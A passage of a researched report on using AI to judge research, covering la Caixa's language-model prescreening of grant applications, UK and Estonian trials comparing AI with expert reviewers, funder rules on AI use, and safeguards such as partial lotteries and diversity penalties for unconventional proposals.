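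The strongest reason to automate is that human review is slow. Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time. The automated researchers in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Carlsmith would use such systems first for safety research that experiments can check, including research on how to evaluate conceptual work.

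This plan depends on the checking methods improving before developers need them. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agrees that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Automation could then widen the gap between capabilities and alignment that it is meant to close. This is one reason he also wants developers to hold back on building more capable systems.

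## Funders' trials, rules and safeguards

Research funders have been slower than AI companies to let AI judge research. One Spanish foundation uses it to screen out weak applications, with a human check, while funders in the UK and Estonia are testing it on applications that people have already judged. These tests mostly measure whether AI agrees with past reviewers, so they can't show whether it recognises good unusual work. The most promising safeguards change the mix of funded proposals without changing the AI judge, but the evidence for them comes mainly from models and small experiments.

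### How la Caixa screens applications

The "la Caixa" Foundation is a large charity that funds health research in Spain and Portugal. Its main health programme gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in 15 to 20. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how the foundation removes weak applications before peer review:

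1. It trains three small language models on the full text of past applications and the scores, from 1 to 8, that reviewers gave them. The models get no personal information about the applicants.
2. Each model sorts the new applications into three classes. In 2023, the bottom class stood for scores below 5.54.
3. The system flags an application for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.
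4. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees read each flagged application. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to peer review with the rest.
5. Each year the foundation retrains the models with the latest applications.

These models only classify text by its statistical similarity to earlier applications that scored well or badly. They have no criteria for good research. Their errors are probably correlated, because two of the three are versions of the same model and all three were trained on the same scores, so requiring all three to agree probably gives less protection than it seems to.

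| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 (real use) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by the human check | 30 | 35 |
| Left for removal | 86 | 63 |
| Rescued applications that reached interviews | 0 | 1 |
| Rescued applications that won funding | 0 | 0 |

In 2023 the system reduced the number of applications reviewers had to assess by about 13%. The foundation was still using it in 2025, according to Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*.

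### What the human check missed

In the 2022 trial, every application also went through normal peer review, so the foundation could see which successful applications the screening would have removed. One flagged project, which both human readers had agreed to discard, won funding. At a success rate of about 5%, 86 ordinary applications would include about four winners, so the screening did pick out weaker applications. But the project it would have removed was very different from those that usually succeed. The peer reviewers were divided on it, with some thinking its impact would be too local.

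Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that the readers may have deferred to the algorithm, since people who overrule one may feel they have to justify it. Deference can't be the whole explanation, because the readers also wanted to discard an eventual winner that the models hadn't flagged. It was one of 13 unflagged applications the foundation had mixed in, and it too was unlike the projects that normally win. Because the readers know well what the programme usually funds, they may find it harder to spot a worthwhile exception.

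In real use, removed applications never get a peer review, so the foundation no longer learns which of them might have won. It could still send a random sample of them to reviewers, but because only one winner was lost in the 2022 trial, it would need years of samples to measure the loss.

Retraining could also reinforce mistakes. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions to treat removed applications as examples of weak ones, even though no peer reviewer has scored them. If the system wrongly removes an unusual application, the models may learn to remove others like it. Experts are supposed to check this training data, but they could miss the same mistake twice. The foundation also hopes to show applicants which sections lowered their predicted score, which would make the system more transparent but also help applicants tailor their proposals to the algorithm.

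### Trials on past applications

In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, starting in October. One is a trial with the UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on research funding. The trial will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made.

UKRI has reason to look for help. Four in five applicants to Innovate UK, its business innovation agency, now use generative AI to prepare their bids, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*. But several of UKRI's eight changes don't rely on AI. One is greater use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. This cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65% in a pilot, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. Funders can therefore speed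 up decisions without AI, although applicants who must review their rivals may be tempted to use it.

UKRI is also funding a smaller project, described in The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*. The project tests AI in four roles: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising other reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality.

A trial on past applications can't harm any applicant, but counting how often AI and the panels agree wouldn't show whether AI narrows research. UKRI could test for that with the same applications. It could measure how novel each one was, as Boudreau and colleagues did, and check whether AI rejects more of the novel ones than the panels did. It could also compare how varied the AI's winners are with how varied the panels' winners were.

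The Estonian Research Council is running a similar trial. According to ERR News' *Prorector*, it compares AI assessments with existing expert assessments of the same projects, using only projects whose teams raised no objection. The council found that systems built specifically for Estonia did considerably worse than large language models, which it now runs in closed environments.

Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice-rector for research, objected that the council's letter to researchers did not explain what task the AI would perform or how the council would judge the results. She asked how the council would make sure that unconventional and high-risk ideas got a fair assessment, and how an applicant could challenge a decision that AI had influenced. She also warned that researchers might begin to tailor their applications to what they think will do well with an algorithm, which would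 create a closed loop through institutions.

The council's director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, replied that the trial is meant to examine these risks, including whether AI favours familiar ideas. She hoped for first conclusions before Christmas. But comparing AI with past experts can't answer Moora's question about unconventional ideas if the experts undervalued them too. It also can't show how applicants would change their behaviour if AI assessed their work, because they wrote these applications for human reviewers.

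### How closely AI scores match expert scores

Two studies published in 2026 suggest what such trials may find. Thelwall and colleagues had six freely available models score the 2,267 UK applications described earlier, whose reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best. It scored each application ten times with differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores.

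| Average correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| One panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma's correlation with the average of all an application's reviewers was higher, at 0.26. Averaging cancels some of the reviewers' individual errors, so this figure doesn't show that Gemma matches a human reviewer. If reviewers correlate at 0.24 with each other, a human reviewer would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others.

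If Gemma chose the better of two applications, it would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models saw only two sections of each application, and the secure system that held the data limited the researchers to fairly small models. Larger and newer models might do better.

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used the 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships that Wennerås and Wold had studied, which are public under Swedish law. Sandström and Thelwall scanned 142 of them, removed personal details, translated the Swedish ones into English and told six models to judge them by the standards of 1994.

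The models' scores correlated with the experts' average at only 0.22, or 0.33 for the best result. For the 26 applications that two expert panels had scored, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full application. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns, not real evaluations. A model that does little better with the full text could easily miss a flaw like the mismatched charging speeds in the battery example.

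### Why agreement with past panels isn't enough

Wennerås and Wold found in Swedish data that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get similar scores from expert reviewers. An AI judge that matched those scores perfectly would reproduce the bias, but its developers would see a perfect result because they used the expert scores as the standard.

The same applies to novelty. Suppose that quality $q$ and novelty $n$ are unrelated and vary by the same amount, and that the panel takes off half a point for every point of novelty:

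$$\text{panel score} = q - 0.5\,n$$

A judge that copies this penalty has a correlation of 1 with the panel, while one that measures quality perfectly has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. A funder that picked the judge with the highest correlation would therefore choose the biased one.

A judge with high overall agreement can still fail on the cases that matter most. If 2% of applications are highly unusual, it could rank all of them badly and its overall correlation would hardly change.

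Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows the correct scores, so they use expert opinion as the best standard available. They also worry that replacing people with AI could make a field slower to respond to new problems, such as a new virus. To learn whether a judge recognises good unusual work, a funder would need to know how the proposals its panels rejected would have turned out.

### Rules for applicants and reviewers

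The NIH banned its reviewers from using generative AI in 2023, even for a first draft of a review. The NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* mainly argues that reviewers can't know where an AI tool will send or store an applicant's ideas. It adds that AI learns only from existing work, so the original thinking the NIH wants from reviewers is "lost and homogenized". A funder could largely solve the confidentiality problem by running a model on its own secure computers, as in the UK study, but this wouldn't make the judgments less uniform.

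The NIH at first let applicants use AI at their own risk. In a 2025 notice, it announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. The rule may discourage people from submitting proposals that AI mostly wrote, but it probably does little about lighter use, which Qian and colleagues linked to more conventional proposals.

The Estonian Research Council (2024) allows applicants to use generative AI if they declare and explain it, but bans reviewers from using it. The declarations are a rare record of AI use that doesn't rely on guessing from word choice. In one round, 88 of 300 applicants declared AI use, and 28% of those 88 won funding (Estonian Research Council, 2025). The rate for the others works out at about 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

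For its 2026 conference, ICML asked authors and reviewers to declare either conservative or permissive use of AI, and matched them accordingly. Sharma and colleagues warn that this matching could amplify any bias between AI-assisted reviews and AI-assisted papers, and that authors might learn to exploit it.

The matching could matter even if reviewers have no such bias, because AI-assisted reviews are more lenient in general. By Sharma and colleagues' within-paper estimates, AI-assisted papers would gain only about 0.02 points over human ones if a quarter of reviews were AI-assisted and the conference assigned them at random. The gain would be 0.34 points if AI-assisted papers got only AI-assisted reviews and human papers got only human ones. The real effect should be smaller, because people who permit AI don't always use it.

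### Judges from different developers

A funder could use AI judges from several companies so that no one company's model dominates. This costs little and should reduce the judges' modest bias toward proposals written by their own model family.

The Swedish study suggests that models from different developers still have a lot in common. Scores from its models, which came from five developers, correlated at 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the experts' scores. This doesn't prove a shared bias, because the models all read the same text, while the experts probably also knew things about the applicants and their laboratories. Averaging the models' scores seemed to help slightly, but the sample was too small to be sure.

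Neither study tested whether a mixed panel is fairer to unusual proposals. Kong and colleagues ran long conversations between models and found that mixing models from different companies did not widen the range of ideas.

### Human panels for outliers

Human readers can rescue an unusual proposal only if they see it and judge it differently from the AI. La Caixa's check comes closest to testing this, and in 2022 it failed on the one flagged project that went on to win.

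The rule that either reader can save an application is sensible, because unusual ideas do better when they need only one supporter. The design is weaker in letting readers know that the algorithm has flagged the applications they are reading. Some readers suggested hiding the flag, but the foundation objected that readers would then have to do a full review, which would remove most of the saving. The foundation could instead mix in more unflagged applications, as it did in the trial, though this would require some extra reading.

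Funders could also send people the proposals that are least like previous ones, or those on which AI judges disagree most, whatever their scores. Thelwall and colleagues similarly suggest using AI scores to identify proposals that all the human reviewers may have misjudged. These ideas still need testing and depend on finding open-minded readers. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary reviewers may not be kinder to the most novel proposals.

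AI may also influence who reviews proposals. The Research Council of Lithuania's *RCL to Use Artificial Intelligence for Expert Selection for the First Time* describes a pilot in which AI helps choose human reviewers but doesn't judge proposals. But a tool that always chose the closest specialists would also choose the harshest reviewers, if the pattern in Boudreau and colleagues' study holds elsewhere.

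### Partial lotteries and reserved funds

In a partial lottery, a funder removes the weakest proposals and picks winners at random from the rest. The judge can't influence the final choice but still decides which proposals enter the draw.

In the earlier example, the judge approves 30% of unconventional proposals and 50% of the rest. Unconventional proposals start at 10% of the total, and the table shows their share under different rules.

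| How the funder chooses | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| The judge decides who enters, then a lottery | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| A light screen passes 80% of unconventional proposals and 90% of others, then a lottery | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| A lottery among all proposals | 10% | 10% |
| The judge fills 95% of places, and 5% go to unconventional proposals | 10.9% | 12.3% |

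A lottery after a strict AI screen does not increase variety, so a funder that wants variety has to keep the screen light. Doing so gives up some useful information, because reviewers' scores predict later output to some extent. Some of la Caixa's readers proposed a lottery after the initial screening. The foundation declined because it estimated that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature and because it considers the interviews essential.

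Stafford (2026) points to a RoRI catalogue of partial lottery trials, but UKRI's eight changes don't include a lottery. Sandström and Thelwall suggest using AI scores to break ties, and Thelwall and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI where funders now use lotteries. This might pick slightly better proposals on average. But an AI that scores conventional work higher would settle most ties in favour of conventional proposals, whereas a lottery wouldn't favour any kind of proposal.

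A small reserved fund does best in the table because all its money goes to proposals the AI judge undervalues. It works like the targeted fresh data in Wei and colleagues' formal model. In practice, someone has to decide what counts as unconventional, and applicants would soon learn to describe ordinary projects that way. If the same AI judge chose the fund's winners, it might pick the most conventional of the unusual proposals. The fund would also waste money if the unusual proposals were weaker. The table is based on the assumption that they aren't, which only a real trial could test.

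### Managing the variety of a whole portfolio

Funders could also measure how similar the proposals they are about to fund are to each other, and take this into account. Xu and colleagues tried this on research suggestions, using a system called DivAlign. For each of 95 AI researchers, it built a detailed profile, generated five possible directions and had a model rate how well each direction suited the researcher. It then gave each researcher one direction, choosing step by step the one with the highest value of

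$$A - \lambda\,\rho$$

Here $A$ is the rating for fit, from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ is the direction's similarity to the closest one already chosen. The weight $\lambda$, set at 0.2, controls how much that similarity counts against the direction.

DivAlign's penalty for repetition cut the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, compared with choosing the best fit for each researcher. The fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. But the same AI model generated the directions and rated the fit, and fit isn't the same as scientific quality. Human judges also tended to prefer DivAlign's sets, but the other sets came from a simpler system that had less information about each researcher, so the penalty may not explain their preference.

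When Xu and colleagues used a stronger model to generate the directions and chose among them only by fit, the nearest-neighbour similarity rose to 0.689. Better models alone may therefore not solve the problem.

A funder could use the same formula with review scores in place of fit. Suppose the company in the battery example has already chosen one additive proposal. A second additive proposal scores 0.8 and has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while the casing proposal scores 0.5 and has a similarity of 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the additive proposal wins by 0.62 to 0.44. The casing proposal wins only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. A mild penalty removes near-duplicates but can't make up for a judge that strongly undervalues an unusual idea. A penalty heavy enough to do so may also lead the funder to choose weak proposals just because they are different.

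The best evidence for encouraging variety comes from He and colleagues' automated loops. Favouring rare kinds of change and rejecting near-repeats kept the ideas more varied and improved the results on new tests. But those loops could test every change within minutes, which a grant funder can't do.

Developers can also widen the range of proposals before judging begins. In *IdeaTaste*, giving each agent a different topic greatly increased variety with little downside. This doesn't protect unusual proposals from a biased judge, so it would work best alongside a change in how the funder selects proposals.

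### Judges trained on later outcomes

An AI judge could learn from how funded projects turned out instead of copying reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sikimić and Radovanović of proposals to Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, in which traditional machine learning predicted a range of project outcomes well. The study didn't compare these predictions with expert scores, and its results may not apply to a general funder, whose projects have much less in common than those of a single physics laboratory.

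The choice of outcome matters a lot, since a judge trained on early citations would learn to favour conventional work. Waiting ten years or more would reduce this problem, but the judge would then learn from an older state of the field. Outcomes can also be unfair. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable vaccine project that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

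Only funded projects have outcomes, so the judge would learn nothing directly about the kinds of proposal that past panels always rejected. This selection could even help unusual work if unusual proposals had to meet a higher standard to be funded, the few that did so performed better than average, and the judge learned to favour similar ones. But with so few examples, it might just as easily learn nothing reliable about them.

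A partial lottery with light screening could supply some of the missing data on how low-ranked proposals turn out, because it would fund some that a panel or an AI judge would have ranked low. The funder could then compare their results with those of highly ranked proposals and train the next AI judge on both. It would have to pay for some projects it expects to fail and wait years for the results.
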